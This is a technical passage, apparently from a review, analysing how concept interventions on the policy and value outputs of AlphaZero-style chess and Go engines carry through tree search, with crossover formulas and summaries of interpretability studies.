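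The formula is an approximation, and it is much more reliable for long searches than for short ones. Grill and colleagues prove that if the ideal shares stay fixed, no move's actual share differs from its ideal share by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves, N is the number of visits, and each move is counted as having one extra visit. With two moves and 100 visits, the bound is one percentage point. With 30 moves, it is 22 points at 100 visits and under 2 points at 1,600.

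### A value advantage needs enough visits

Suppose A and B start with equal values and keep their priors of 0.7 and 0.3. A receives 70% of the visits at any search budget, so the engine plays A. An intervention then makes B's value 0.10 higher than A's without changing the priors.

With c = 2 and 100 visits, c√N is 20. Writing x for α − Q_B, the condition on the total is

14 / (x + 0.10) + 6 / x = 100

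The solution is x ≈ 0.142, which gives A about 58 visits and B about 42. The engine still plays A, even though B now has the higher value. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Total visits | Visits to A | Visits to B | Played move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 42 | A |
| 256 | 128 | 128 | Tie |
| 800 | 296 | 504 | B |
| 1,600 | 462 | 1,138 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,310 | 8,690 | B |

The crossover is the budget at which both moves have N/2 visits. Setting their scores equal at that point gives

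Q_A + 2cP_A / √N = Q_B + 2cP_B / √N

and therefore, with ΔQ = Q_B − Q_A,

N* = [2c(P_A − P_B) / ΔQ]²

Here N* is [2 × 2 × 0.4 / 0.10]² = 256. Keeping the 1 in the denominator would lower it to about 252.

The number of visits needed is inversely proportional to the square of the value advantage, so small value effects need far more search than large ones. An advantage of 0.20 would be enough after 64 visits, while an advantage of 0.05 would need 1,024.

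A player that simply picks the move with the highest value switches from A to B when δ_B − δ_A > q_A − q_B, as derived earlier for shared and relative shifts. For a search of N visits over two moves, the condition becomes

δ_B − δ_A > (q_A − q_B) + 2c(P_A − P_B) / √N

The extra term is the prior's advantage in units of value. In the example, it is 0.16 at 100 visits, 0.04 at 1,600 and 0.016 at 10,000.

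### What the crossover formula leaves out

The formula assumes two moves, fixed values and a constant c, and each assumption can shift the crossover considerably.

Other moves also receive visits. If A and B together receive a share σ of the visits, each has σN/2 at the crossover, and σΔQ replaces ΔQ in the formula. If half the visits go to other moves, the crossover in the example rises from 256 to 1,024.

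The values also change during the search. If B's advantage depends on a line five moves deep, ΔQ may be zero or negative for the first few hundred visits before it starts to grow. The played move would then change later than the formula predicts from the final values.

The constant differs between engines. The same intervention has its crossover at about 195 visits with c = 1.745, at 400 with c = 2.5 and at 740 with c = 3.4. In Leela, c also grows during the search, and Sandmann and colleagues list a growth factor of 3.894 and a base of 38,739. If these enter in the usual logarithmic form,

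c = 1.745 + 3.894 log(1 + N/38,739)

then c is about 1.90 at 1,600 visits and 14.5 at a million. The weight λ still falls between those budgets, from 0.048 to 0.015, but it would have fallen to 0.002 with a constant c. A prior can therefore keep some influence in very long searches.

Leela also flattens the policy before using it as a prior. By default, it divides the policy head's scores by 1.359 before the softmax, which turns a 70–30 preference into roughly 65–35 and lowers the crossover in the example from 256 to 146. The division shrinks every change in the log odds between two moves by the same factor, so a change of 0.9 becomes 0.66 in the prior.

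Finally, Leela may stop before it has used its search budget, because one of its settings ends the search when no other move can overtake the leader. At its default value of 1.33, the setting also drops trailing moves somewhat before that point, so the search could miss a move that would have taken the lead just before the budget ran out.

The crossover formula implies that an intervention can also change the played move by shrinking the differences between values, without reordering the moves. Suppose B's value is 0.10 higher than A's before the intervention. The crossover is then at 256 visits, so a search of 800 visits plays B. If the intervention halves every evaluation, B's lead falls to 0.05 and the crossover rises to 1,024 visits. The same search now plays A, although B still has the higher value and the policy has not changed. The amplification formula of Schut and colleagues could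 have this effect in a search, because it shrinks the original activations and may pull v towards zero.

The effect of a changed evaluation depends on the engine. Grill and colleagues ran their experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. Halving every value makes no difference in MuZero, because it rescales the values in each search so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

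### A changed prior loses influence

In the reverse case, A is the better move by 0.10, and a policy intervention swaps the original priors of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B without changing the values. The policy head's top move changes from A to B. A search of 100 visits gives B about 58 and plays it. A search of 1,600 visits gives B only 462 and A 1,138, so it plays A, as it would have without the intervention. The crossover is again at 256 visits.

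When two moves have equal value, the prior always affects how the search divides visits between them. If A and B were equally good, B would receive 70% of the visits after the swap, whether the search ran for 100 visits or a million.

A move with a lower value still gets some visits. When ΔQ is large compared with λ, the weaker move gets about cP√N/ΔQ visits, where P is its prior, so its visits grow with the square root of the budget while its share of all visits shrinks. Frankston and Howard show the same pattern in a game with two slot machines, where the search never stops choosing the machine that pays out less often, but chooses it with decreasing frequency.

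When a move has a very small prior, the prior mainly affects when the search first tries it. Suppose one move has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.30, and another has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. Leela's default reduction sets the second move's provisional value about 0.33 below the first move's value. With c = 2, the search first tries the second move after roughly 450 visits. If an intervention doubles that move's prior to 0.02, the search first tries it after about 150 visits, so it would find a winning sacrifice in about a third as many visits. Researchers could easily overlook a change from 1% to 2% if they looked only at the policy's top move, or even at the policy's divergence from the original.

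AlphaZero assigns a fixed provisional value instead. Leela's developers give this value as 0 in their primer and as −1 in the 2018 post. The search would first try the move with a prior of 0.01 after about 400 visits if the value is 0, and after about 4,400 if it is −1.

### Intervening only at the root

Intervention studies usually run the network on a single position. The closest equivalent in a search is to intervene only at the root (the current board position) and leave the network unchanged for every position the search examines after that.

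A move's Q averages the evaluations of positions after the move, so it doesn't include the root's own evaluation, which describes the position before it. An intervention that lowers the root's v from 0.30 to 0.10 therefore changes none of the evaluations that the search compares.

An intervention can affect the search indirectly through the provisional values given to untried moves. *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread with worked examples from the Go program Leela Zero, shows that the first provisional value equals the root's evaluation. An intervention that raises this evaluation by 0.20 therefore initially raises the provisional value of every untried move by 0.20. In Leela Chess Zero, the effect soon fades because the provisional value depends on the root's average, in which the root's own evaluation counts only once. After 100 visits, the increase has shrunk to 0.002.

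Leela Zero uses the network's evaluation of the parent position instead of the average, so the change would last there. With the settings of the previous example, the search would first try the move with a prior of 0.01 after about 190 visits instead of about 450. In an engine with fixed provisional values, the root's evaluation does not affect the choice of move. The same is true at the root of T82's self-play searches, where every untried move starts with the value of a certain win so that the search examines each at least once.

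A changed root prior, by contrast, enters the selection rule directly and stays there for the whole search. Intervening only at the root can therefore change the played move through the policy, but almost never through the value. If researchers steered T82 on the current position alone, found a large change in v and then saw the engine play its usual move, they would learn very little about whether the concept matters for play, because that result follows from the design of the search.

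### Intervening at every node

For a value effect to reach the played move, researchers must also intervene when the network evaluates the positions after the candidate moves. The simplest way is to add the same vector to the activations in every pass of the network. This creates a problem because the network evaluates each position from the perspective of the side to move, which alternates.

Suppose White is to move at the root and the intervention adds δ = 0.20 to v in every position, for instance because the direction represents the safety of the moving side's king.

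| Depth in the tree | Side to move | Change in v | Change from White's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | White | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1 | Black | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | White | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | Black | +0.20 | −0.20 |

At depth d, the change from the root player's viewpoint is (−1)^d δ. A move's average evaluation therefore changes by δ(e − o), where e and o are the shares of its evaluations at even and odd depths.

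This difference depends on the shape of the tree. A move with a single visit has one evaluation, at depth 1, so its value drops by 0.20. If a move has 1 evaluation at depth 1, 10 at depth 2 and 30 at depth 3, its average changes by 0.20 × (10 − 31)/41, or about −0.10. If another move has the same counts plus 40 evaluations at depth 4, its average changes by 0.20 × (50 − 31)/81, or about +0.05. The second move gains 0.15 on the first, which is more than the 0.10 that was enough to change the played move after 256 visits. This gain has nothing to do with the concept, because the intervention changed every evaluation by the same amount.

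The provisional values of untried moves can add to the distortion. A positive δ raises the parent's own evaluation, which makes untried moves look better, but each move looks worse once the search has tried it. Early in the search, this would spread the visits over more moves. A negative δ would do the opposite.

To control for these artefacts, researchers could add δ directly to the value head's output in every position, without changing the activations, and count how often the played move changes. Only move changes from the intervention beyond that number would be evidence about the concept.

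### A shift fixed to one colour

The alternation disappears if the intervention always favours the same player. Researchers could reverse the sign of the push whenever Black is to move. This assumes that opposite pushes have opposite effects on v, which is reasonable only for small pushes. For a concept such as White's king safety, it would be better to use a direction for the moving side's king when White is to move and a separate direction for the opponent's king when Black is to move.

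If such an intervention adds the same δ to White's evaluation in every position, all of White's moves gain δ and all of Black's moves lose δ from Black's viewpoint, so the comparisons between moves stay the same at every node. In Leela, the provisional values of untried moves shift along with the averages of tried ones, so the visits hardly change. If the provisional values are fixed, a positive δ makes White's tried moves look better relative to the untried ones, which narrows the search at White's turns and widens it at Black's.

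The main exception is endings with exact scores, which do not shift. Suppose White can repeat the position for a draw, worth exactly 0, or play on in a position that the network evaluates at −0.10. Normally the search chooses the draw. An intervention that adds 0.15 to White's evaluation everywhere raises the value of playing on to 0.05, so the search chooses that instead. White's order of preference among the moves that avoid the draw does not change.

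Chess programmers produce this effect on purpose and call it contempt. According to *To analysis.sesse.net owner : disable contempt*, a forum thread about an analysis website, Stockfish added 0.21 pawns for the player to move at the root, or half as much in the endgame, and kept the bonus on that player's side throughout the tree. Other programs change the score of a draw instead. Mediocre Chess' *Contempt factor* describes scoring a repetition at −50 instead of 0, so that the engine avoids the draw unless it is more than 50 points behind. The forum thread treats the two methods as equivalent in match play, which agrees with the cancellation argument. Shifting every unfinished position by the same amount changes only how those positions compare with draws, because checkmates stay at the ends of the scale.

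In analysis, though, Stockfish's version made the displayed evaluation jump from move to move, because the bonus changed sides whenever the player at the root did. An intervention tied to the root player would have the same problem over a whole game. Tying it to White or Black avoids this. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a mode fixed to White's side, and for games White must win it recommends a draw score of −1, the same as a loss.

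A colour-fixed concept intervention could therefore change the played move just by acting as contempt. To detect this, researchers should separately analyse positions where a repetition, stalemate or other draw is within reach.

The cancellation is also incomplete because real interventions do not shift every evaluation equally. Even a constant change to the value head's internal scores changes v less near the ends of its scale, and most concepts will matter more in some positions than in others. The resulting differences between moves can lead the search to choose a different move.

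### Averaging weakens local changes, and the search can restore them

A move's Q is the average of all the evaluations below it, so changing one of them has little effect. If the intervention changes v by δ in a single position, Q for a move with n visits changes by δ/n. Frankston and Howard use a variant of the search that also gives each position's own evaluation a weight of 1/N. In their worked example, the network's evaluation of the starting position has a weight of 1/1,003.

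When a concept appears in only some of the positions below a move, the intervention's effect on the move's average value shrinks in proportion. For instance, if an intervention lowers v by 0.30 wherever a certain knight is pinned, and the knight is pinned in a fifth of the positions below a move, the move's average drops by 0.06.

But an intervention can change which positions the search examines. If it makes one of the opponent's replies stronger, the search visits that reply more often, which gives the reply's value more weight in the average. Suppose Black has two replies to White's move A, each with a prior of 0.5 and each leading to positions worth 0.30 to White. An intervention lowers the value of every position after one of the replies to 0. Perfect play by Black would reduce the value of A to 0. When the visit formula is applied to Black's choice with c = 2, the average falls towards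 0 as visits accumulate. The table also gives the average when the stronger reply has a prior of 0.05.

| Visits below A | Value of A, stronger reply has prior 0.5 | Value of A, stronger reply has prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The policy head therefore also affects how much of a value effect reaches the root. After 100 visits, more than three quarters of the possible drop of 0.30 has reached the root if the stronger reply has a prior of 0.5, but only about two fifths if its prior is 0.05.

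The two columns also show that a policy intervention can change A's value on its own. If it lowers the prior of the stronger reply from 0.5 to 0.05 and leaves every evaluation unchanged, the value of A after 100 visits rises from 0.07 to 0.18, because the search visits the weaker reply more often. After 1,000 visits, the difference shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.03.

A policy intervention at every node changes which moves the search examines for both the player and the opponent. For example, steering T82 to give less weight to the opponent's threats might help the search find a winning sacrifice at the root but delay its examination of the best defence. Sandmann and colleagues tested a policy change throughout the tree by replacing the final policy in every position with the one read from layer 13. They left the value head unchanged, so any difference in the played move came from the priors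 alone.

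## How much of the effect survives in the moves played after search?

No published study appears to have applied a concept intervention inside a full tree search and reported the moves played. Sandmann and colleagues scored their concept steering on T82's policy alone. Schut and colleagues used search trees only to find concepts. They compared the search's top line of play with lines that had lower values or fewer visits, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two. They then tested the concepts on the policy's top move.

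The closest evidence comes from experiments that replaced T82's policy with another during search, or that changed the board. They suggest that a policy effect can be large in the raw network and almost disappear after a few hundred visits, at least when one move is much better than the rest. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for value effects.

### Two policies with the same value head

Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's engine on their 8,648 forgotten puzzles and on the 23,601 puzzles that the final policy solves. In a forgotten puzzle, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the final policy does not. They compared the ordinary T82 with a version that uses the policy from layer 13, the next-to-last layer, instead of the final policy throughout the search, so only the priors differ.

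The engine searched with its default settings and a budget of 1 to 2,048 nodes (positions in the tree). With one node, it played the policy's top move. A puzzle counted as solved if the engine played the first move of the solution.

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles, final-layer policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer-13 policy | Solved puzzles, final-layer policy | Solved puzzles, layer-13 policy |
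|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | >99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | >99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

On the solved puzzles, the swap changes the move in 23.3% of cases without search. It changes the played move in about 1.4% of cases with eight nodes of search and about 0.03% with 800 nodes.

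The two versions play the same move whenever both solve a puzzle, so their solve rates on the forgotten puzzles limit how often their moves can differ. They differ in at least 43.7% of these puzzles without search, and in at least 0.8% and at most 3.6% with 800 nodes of search.

The policy still affects how much search the engine needs. The ordinary network needs roughly two to three and a half times as many nodes as the layer-13 version to solve the same share of forgotten puzzles, based on interpolation between the tested budgets. The change would therefore matter much more when the engine has little time to search than when it has a lot.

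Puzzles favour the search because the winning move is far better than the alternatives. In the rook sacrifice DsaGi, the value head scores the position after the winning capture about 1.7 higher than the position after the policy's preferred move. For this gap, the crossover formula gives less than one visit, so the search should switch to the capture almost as soon as it has tried both moves. With the same priors and a gap of 0.05, the switch would take about 390 visits. In quiet positions, where several moves are nearly equal, a policy effect should survive much more often than these solve rates suggest.

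The same figures limit how much concept steering could add to search. Steering T82 against the concept of opponent threats recovered 71.7% of forgotten puzzles when the policy played without search. An ordinary 800-node search already finds the first move in 97.8% of these puzzles, so steering could add at most 2.2 percentage points. With eight nodes, it could add up to 46.3 points. Whether it would add anything is unknown, because steering the trunk would probably change the evaluations as well as the priors.

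### When the value head is wrong

The policy head could have learned to neglect the winning moves in forgotten puzzles from its training targets, if self-play searches neglected them too. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues searched every puzzle using the settings from the self-play run that generated T82's training data. These settings add random noise to the priors at the root and stop the search once further visits barely change the distribution of visits among moves. Searches on forgotten puzzles took a median of 861 visits.

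The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average. It was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles and had the highest average value in 99.5%. If these positions had come up in training, the training target would therefore have favored the correct move.

The policy read from layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer raises the cross-entropy, which is the policy term of the training loss, from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten puzzles and lowers it from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the override is a failure of the network rather than of its objective. However, the finished T82 guided these searches, and the networks that played the training games may have produced somewhat different targets.

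The search missed the solution in 49 puzzles (0.6%). In most of them, the value head rated the position after the correct move as losing, so the search gave that move few visits.

However, one wrong evaluation usually doesn't prevent the search from finding the solution. In 3.0% of forgotten puzzles, about 259, the value head's win probability is no higher after the correct move than after the policy's move. Even if all 49 failures were among these, the search solved at least 210 of them. Evaluations of later positions must have outweighed the initial mistake.

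The errors in the puzzles arise without any intervention and can disappear a move or two later. A concept intervention at every node could push the later evaluations in the same direction, so that searching deeper would not correct the error. The puzzle results are therefore better evidence about a value effect in a single position than about one that extends through the whole tree.

### Go positions that mislead a search

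The added stones in one Go experiment are present throughout the search tree. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for positions in which one or two meaningless extra stones make a strong program blunder. They counted a stone as meaningless if placing it was worth no more than passing, and they placed the stones inside territory that one player already controlled. They used a stronger agent, running 800 simulations per position, to check that the winning chances stayed about the same.

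The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks that played without search and more than 58% of the time against agents that used 50 simulations. More simulations generally made the attack harder.

In one example, the Go program KataGo could capture a large group of white stones by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones, KataGo instead played at E11 to save four of its own stones, a mistake that amateurs can recognise. The policy gave E1 too small a prior for the search to discover the move's strength within its budget of 50 simulations. As in the forgotten puzzles, the policy can delay the search's discovery of a good move.

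The added stones remain on the board in nearly every position the search examines, so they can disturb both the priors and the evaluations throughout the search tree. In this respect they resemble an intervention at every node more than one at the root. But they change the network's input, and nobody has shown which internal concepts they affect.

The 90% and 58% figures each count positions for which the attack found at least one harmful placement among many candidates, so the fall between them does not measure the share of effects that survives a search. A concept direction that researchers choose in advance is not selected from many candidates for its harm, so it would probably change the played move less often.

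Lan and colleagues also define separate attacks on the two outputs. A value attack succeeds if the network's estimate of the winning chances becomes wrong, whatever move it recommends. A policy attack succeeds only if the recommended move loses much of the position's value. A successful value attack can therefore leave the recommended move unchanged, even without search.

### What if one head were useless?

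Neumann and Gros argue that AlphaZero would play almost randomly if its value head were replaced with a random function, but only somewhat worse if its policy head were replaced with a uniform distribution. They offer this as an intuitive explanation and report no measurement. They reason that the prior's influence fades as the search grows, while the averaged evaluations continue to determine which moves receive visits.

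Like AlphaZero, actor-critic agents, a common family of reinforcement-learning systems, have a policy output and a value output. An actor-critic agent draws its actions directly from the policy. The value output helps train the policy but has no influence on the actions once training is over, so replacing it with random numbers at test time would not change them. An intervention confined to the value side therefore cannot change what the agent does, however strongly it changes the estimated result. In AlphaZero, the same intervention can change the played move through the search.

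How far the argument holds for AlphaZero depends on the search budget. With a single node, the engine plays the policy's top move. Random evaluations would then do no harm, while a uniform policy would make the choice of move arbitrary. Neumann and Gros describe the reverse for longer searches.

It also depends on what "random" means. Suppose that every position receives an independent random value with standard deviation σ, and that two moves have each received half of N visits. The difference between their average values then has a typical size of

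2σ / √N

while the advantage that the prior gives to move A is, as in the crossover calculation,

2c(P_A − P_B) / √N

The noise and the prior's effect shrink at the same rate, so a longer search does not let the noise overwhelm the prior. For values spread evenly between −1 and 1, σ is about 0.58. With c = 2 and priors of 0.7 and 0.3, the noise is 1.15/√N and the prior's effect is 1.6/√N, so the move with the higher prior would usually stay ahead. This rough estimate ignores how the search favours replies that happen to look good, but it suggests that play would follow the policy more than Neumann and Gros expect.

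A random function that gives similar values to similar positions would do more damage. It might give high values to all the positions after one move and low ones to all those after another, and averaging would not remove the difference. A concept intervention would act more like this, since a concept such as a weak king tends to persist from one position to the next.

How much a uniform policy weakens play depends on the game. Neumann and Gros used small networks and 300 search steps per move. That is enough to try every move many times without guidance in Connect Four, where a player has at most seven moves per turn, but it would not be enough to try every point on an empty 361-point Go board once.

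### From value to policy through training

Everything so far concerns a network with fixed weights. During training, a value effect can also influence play more slowly, through the policy head. The search concentrates visits on the root moves with the highest average values, and the policy head is then trained to match the visit counts, which is why *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* calls the search a policy improvement operator.

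The training loss makes the direction of the change explicit. Let ℓ_a be the policy head's score for move a before the softmax, p_a the resulting probability and π_a the move's share of the search visits. The derivative of the policy loss with respect to the score is

∂L / ∂ℓ_a = p_a − π_a

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to this derivative, so a move's score rises whenever its share of the search visits exceeds its policy probability. On forgotten puzzles, the final policy gives the correct move a median probability of 15.9%, far below the move's average share of the search visits. Training on these positions would therefore raise the correct move's score strongly.

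The earlier example of two moves with priors of 0.7 and 0.3 shows how a value effect could build up. An intervention gives B a value 0.10 higher than A's and initially leaves the priors alone. Suppose that the search runs for 800 visits with c = 2, that the policy head learns each target exactly, and that B keeps its advantage. The visit formula then gives:

| Training round | Prior for B | B's share of the visits |
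|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 93% |
| 4 | 93% | 97% |

After the first round, B would be the policy's top move even without search. After four rounds, the policy would give A almost no probability. A real network would learn more slowly, because a training step on one position also changes its outputs on others.

The value head would also continue to learn from game results, so if B were not really better, lost games would gradually reduce B's false advantage. The policy could then shift back towards A, but only after favouring the worse move for some time.

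A shared shift cannot have an effect this way because it leaves the visit counts, and therefore the policy target, unchanged. The exceptions are positions from which the search can reach a draw or another exactly scored result.

Intervention studies freeze the weights, so the policy effects they report do not include the slow influence that value has on policy during training. A concept could have shaped the policy this way and still affect only the value output when researchers later push the activations along its direction.

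### Search before network: concepts in Hex

An early study of the board game Hex compared the search with the network throughout training. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. One basic concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and still connects the pieces.

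In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues examined nine concepts at 21 stages in the training of an AlphaZero agent on a 9 by 9 board. For each concept, they trained linear probes on 2,500 boards to test whether the network represented it, and built 100 boards to test whether the agent could use it. On the boards built for helpful concepts, such as the bridge, the agent would win if it played the expected moves and lose otherwise.

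The search began to pass these tests before the policy network did, so early in training it overrode the policy's choices. Play also began to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts and that the network learns them as its policy is trained to match the search.

This order of events fits the slow route, but it does not show that a value effect started the process. The researchers did not change any representation, and they state that their results do not establish a causal link between a concept's representation and its use. Their tests also placed the agent close to a win. Search can find such wins by reaching the end of the game, where the rules determine the result, even if the value head has learned nothing about bridges. The policy's knowledge may therefore have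 come from the rules as much as from the value head.

Lovering and colleagues' measurements suggest that this agent's search used a concept before the trunk learned it. Lovering and colleagues also considered the opposite order possible, since the trunk could have learned the concept first because it helped predict the winner, and the search could then have used it through the value head. The two methods may differ in sensitivity, because a slight preference is enough for search to choose the right move, but a probe can detect a concept only if its pattern is consistent across many boards.

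The training route has little effect on moves in dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the outcome, whoever fills them. At the end of training, the agent still played these pointless moves in 25% of the tests that checked for them. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that does not change the result. When all moves lead to the same result, their search values do not steer the policy away from the pointless ones.

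### Training the policy on values without a search

Values can also change a policy without any tree search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, fine-tuned a newer Leela network by letting it play against itself with one network evaluation per position. They judged each move by its advantage:

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the expected score, from 0 to 1, for the side to move, and s′ is the position after the move. The formula subtracts v(s′) from 1 because the opponent moves next. If the network's estimate is 0.5 before a move and 0.3 for the opponent after it, the advantage is 0.2, and training raises the probability of that move. A second term in the loss penalised the policy for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly.

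About 2,000 training steps raised the network's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength without search stayed level or rose slightly. The original network had ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed, so a modest change in probability was often enough to make the solution its first choice.

The experiment shows that evaluations can reshape a policy within a short period of training, but it does not isolate a value effect, because the value head kept learning at the same time. A version that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo in playing strength. An intervention that raises an engine's puzzle solve rate could therefore also make it play worse games.

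The fine-tuning recovered no puzzle in which the original policy gave the solution a probability below about 5%. In this kind of training, the policy learns only from moves it plays, so it has little chance to learn that a move it almost never tries is good. T82's self-play search is less restricted because its settings make it evaluate every legal move at the root at least once, even one with a prior far below 5%.

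## Which output shows that a concept is used?

"An engine uses a concept" can mean three things. The network may use the concept to evaluate positions, so that changing the concept's representation changes the estimated result. The network may use it in forming move preferences, so that the same change alters the probabilities the policy head assigns to moves. Or the engine may use it in play, so that the change leads to a different move after a search of a given length.

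None of these three claims implies another. For example, being down a pawn that can't be won back changes the evaluation but has little effect on which move to choose. A preference between two drawing moves affects only the choice of move. All three claims need controls, because almost any intervention on the activations slightly changes every output.

### The evaluation

Many of the concepts that researchers test began as evaluation terms. Stockfish 8, for example, scores king safety, threats and mobility separately and adds up the scores. If a network uses a concept in the same way, intervening on the concept should change v in nearly every position that contains it, even where the choice of move is easy. That makes v a sensitive measure, and it is also the output that the search averages.

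The objection to using v is that it responds to things that have nothing to do with the choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain a program's moves by removing one piece at a time and scoring the moves again. In one example, White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps a black rook and queen and is protected by a knight on a4. White's queen on d1 plays no part in this, but removing it greatly lowers the value of the position and of every move, including the bishop move. Measures based on these values therefore mark the queen as important. The paper argues that a measure should ignore changes that affect all moves alike.

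Their argument concerns explanations of a move. A queen affects who will win, so a shared shift is a real effect on evaluation, and v is the right output for that claim. It is harder to show that the effect is specific to the concept. In the pin study, pushing along a related direction changed the predicted values more than pushing along the pin direction. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* argues that comparisons with random directions can overstate how far a concept drives behaviour. A change in v therefore supports a claim about a particular concept only if it exceeds the changes from related concepts as well as from random directions.

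### The policy

The policy is a better guide than the value output v to which move an engine will choose. The policy head ranks the moves against each other, and its softmax cancels any amount added equally to all their scores. When an engine plays without search, it also plays the policy's top move.

Changes in the policy are hard to measure. Counting how often the top move changes misses small effects and overcounts near-ties between moves. The log odds of a move reflect small effects but can make them look important. For example, raising a move's probability from 0.1% to 0.7% adds 1.95 to its log odds, but the policy still almost never plays it.

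Sandmann and colleagues report both measures for their cuts to T82's look-ahead connections and to control connections. The figures come from forgotten puzzles where the correct move ranked first at the next-to-last layer.

| Connections cut | Correct move loses first place | Its log odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
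| The look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The most attended other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Cutting the look-ahead connection in L12H12 displaced the correct move about three times as often as the control did, and caused a large fall in log odds about nine times as often. The control displaced many correct moves because they were often only narrowly ahead, with a median probability of 39%. Log odds therefore separated the effect from general disturbance better in this test, although the ninefold ratio depends on the cutoff of 1 for a large fall. Displacement shows whether the effect was large enough to change the choice.

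Researchers seldom explain why they chose one measure over another. Sandmann and colleagues do justify using log odds for forgotten puzzles, because the correct move in these puzzles is not the final policy's first choice, so a flip count would detect nothing. For their steering experiments, they use the puzzle solve rate from Ruoss and colleagues. Schut and colleagues also score the policy's top move.

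### The played move

The played move is the behaviour itself, and playing strength measures its consequences over whole games. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) argue for using strength to measure a concept's importance. For each concept, such as one side having the only pair of bishops, they removed every position containing it from the training data and trained a version of Stockfish's small evaluation network on the rest. Each version then played 9,000 games against a normally trained one.

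| Concept missing from the training data | Loss of strength (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair in the normal network with almost the same accuracy, but losing the bishop-pair concept reduced playing strength about twice as much. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of a linear probe had a correlation of 0.69 with the loss of strength. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training predicted the loss better, with a correlation of 0.92 for a neural-network probe. These correlations are rough because they come from only six concepts.

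This method changes what the network learns, so it does not show whether a finished network uses a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson also caution that removing positions may remove correlated concepts along with the intended one. Strength is also an insensitive measure, because with 900 games instead of 9,000, the margin of error would roughly triple to about 12 Elo, more than the whole effect of the knight pair.

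The played move also depends on the search budget. With 800 nodes of search, replacing T82's policy with the one from layer 13 seemed to have almost no effect on solved puzzles, although it often changed the move without search. Reporting results at several budgets helps distinguish an effect that disappears with more search from one that was never there.

Researchers can also find out which output produced an effect by changing only one of them. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) does this for Go and for Gomoku, a game of five in a row. It keeps a trained network fixed and changes only the priors at the root, for example by replacing them with scores from a set of tactical rules when a player can complete or block a row of five. The search uses the network's own priors everywhere else in the tree, and the value head never uses the rules. Any difference in the move played must therefore come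 from the root priors.

Applying the same idea to a concept intervention means running four searches: with the original outputs, with only the priors altered, with only the values altered, and with both altered. Sandmann and colleagues' policy swap changes only the priors.

### Differences in value between moves

A fourth measure uses the value head to compare moves. Researchers evaluate the position after each of two moves, A and B, with and without the intervention, and compute the change in the gap:

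ΔG = (q′_B − q′_A) − (q_B − q_A)

Here q is a move's value for the player who makes it, and the prime marks the value under the intervention. Shifts shared by the moves cancel, as they do in the policy, but the result is in the same unit as v. It has no threshold, so it includes small effects. It can also be used directly in the crossover formula, which estimates how much search it would take for the new gap to change the chosen move.

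Puri and colleagues make the case for a measure of this kind, though for pieces on the board and not for activations. They apply a softmax to the values Q of all the moves and record how far the chosen move's share P falls when they remove a piece:

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b), Δp = P_before − P_after

They then reduce the score if the removal also rearranges the other moves. With D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of the other moves after and before the removal, the score is

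S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Forty chess players solved 72.4% of puzzles with the resulting maps of important pieces, 56.7% with no maps, and 40.8% with maps based on changes in the position's value and the policy. These results show which maps help people find a move, but they are weaker evidence about what the program computed.

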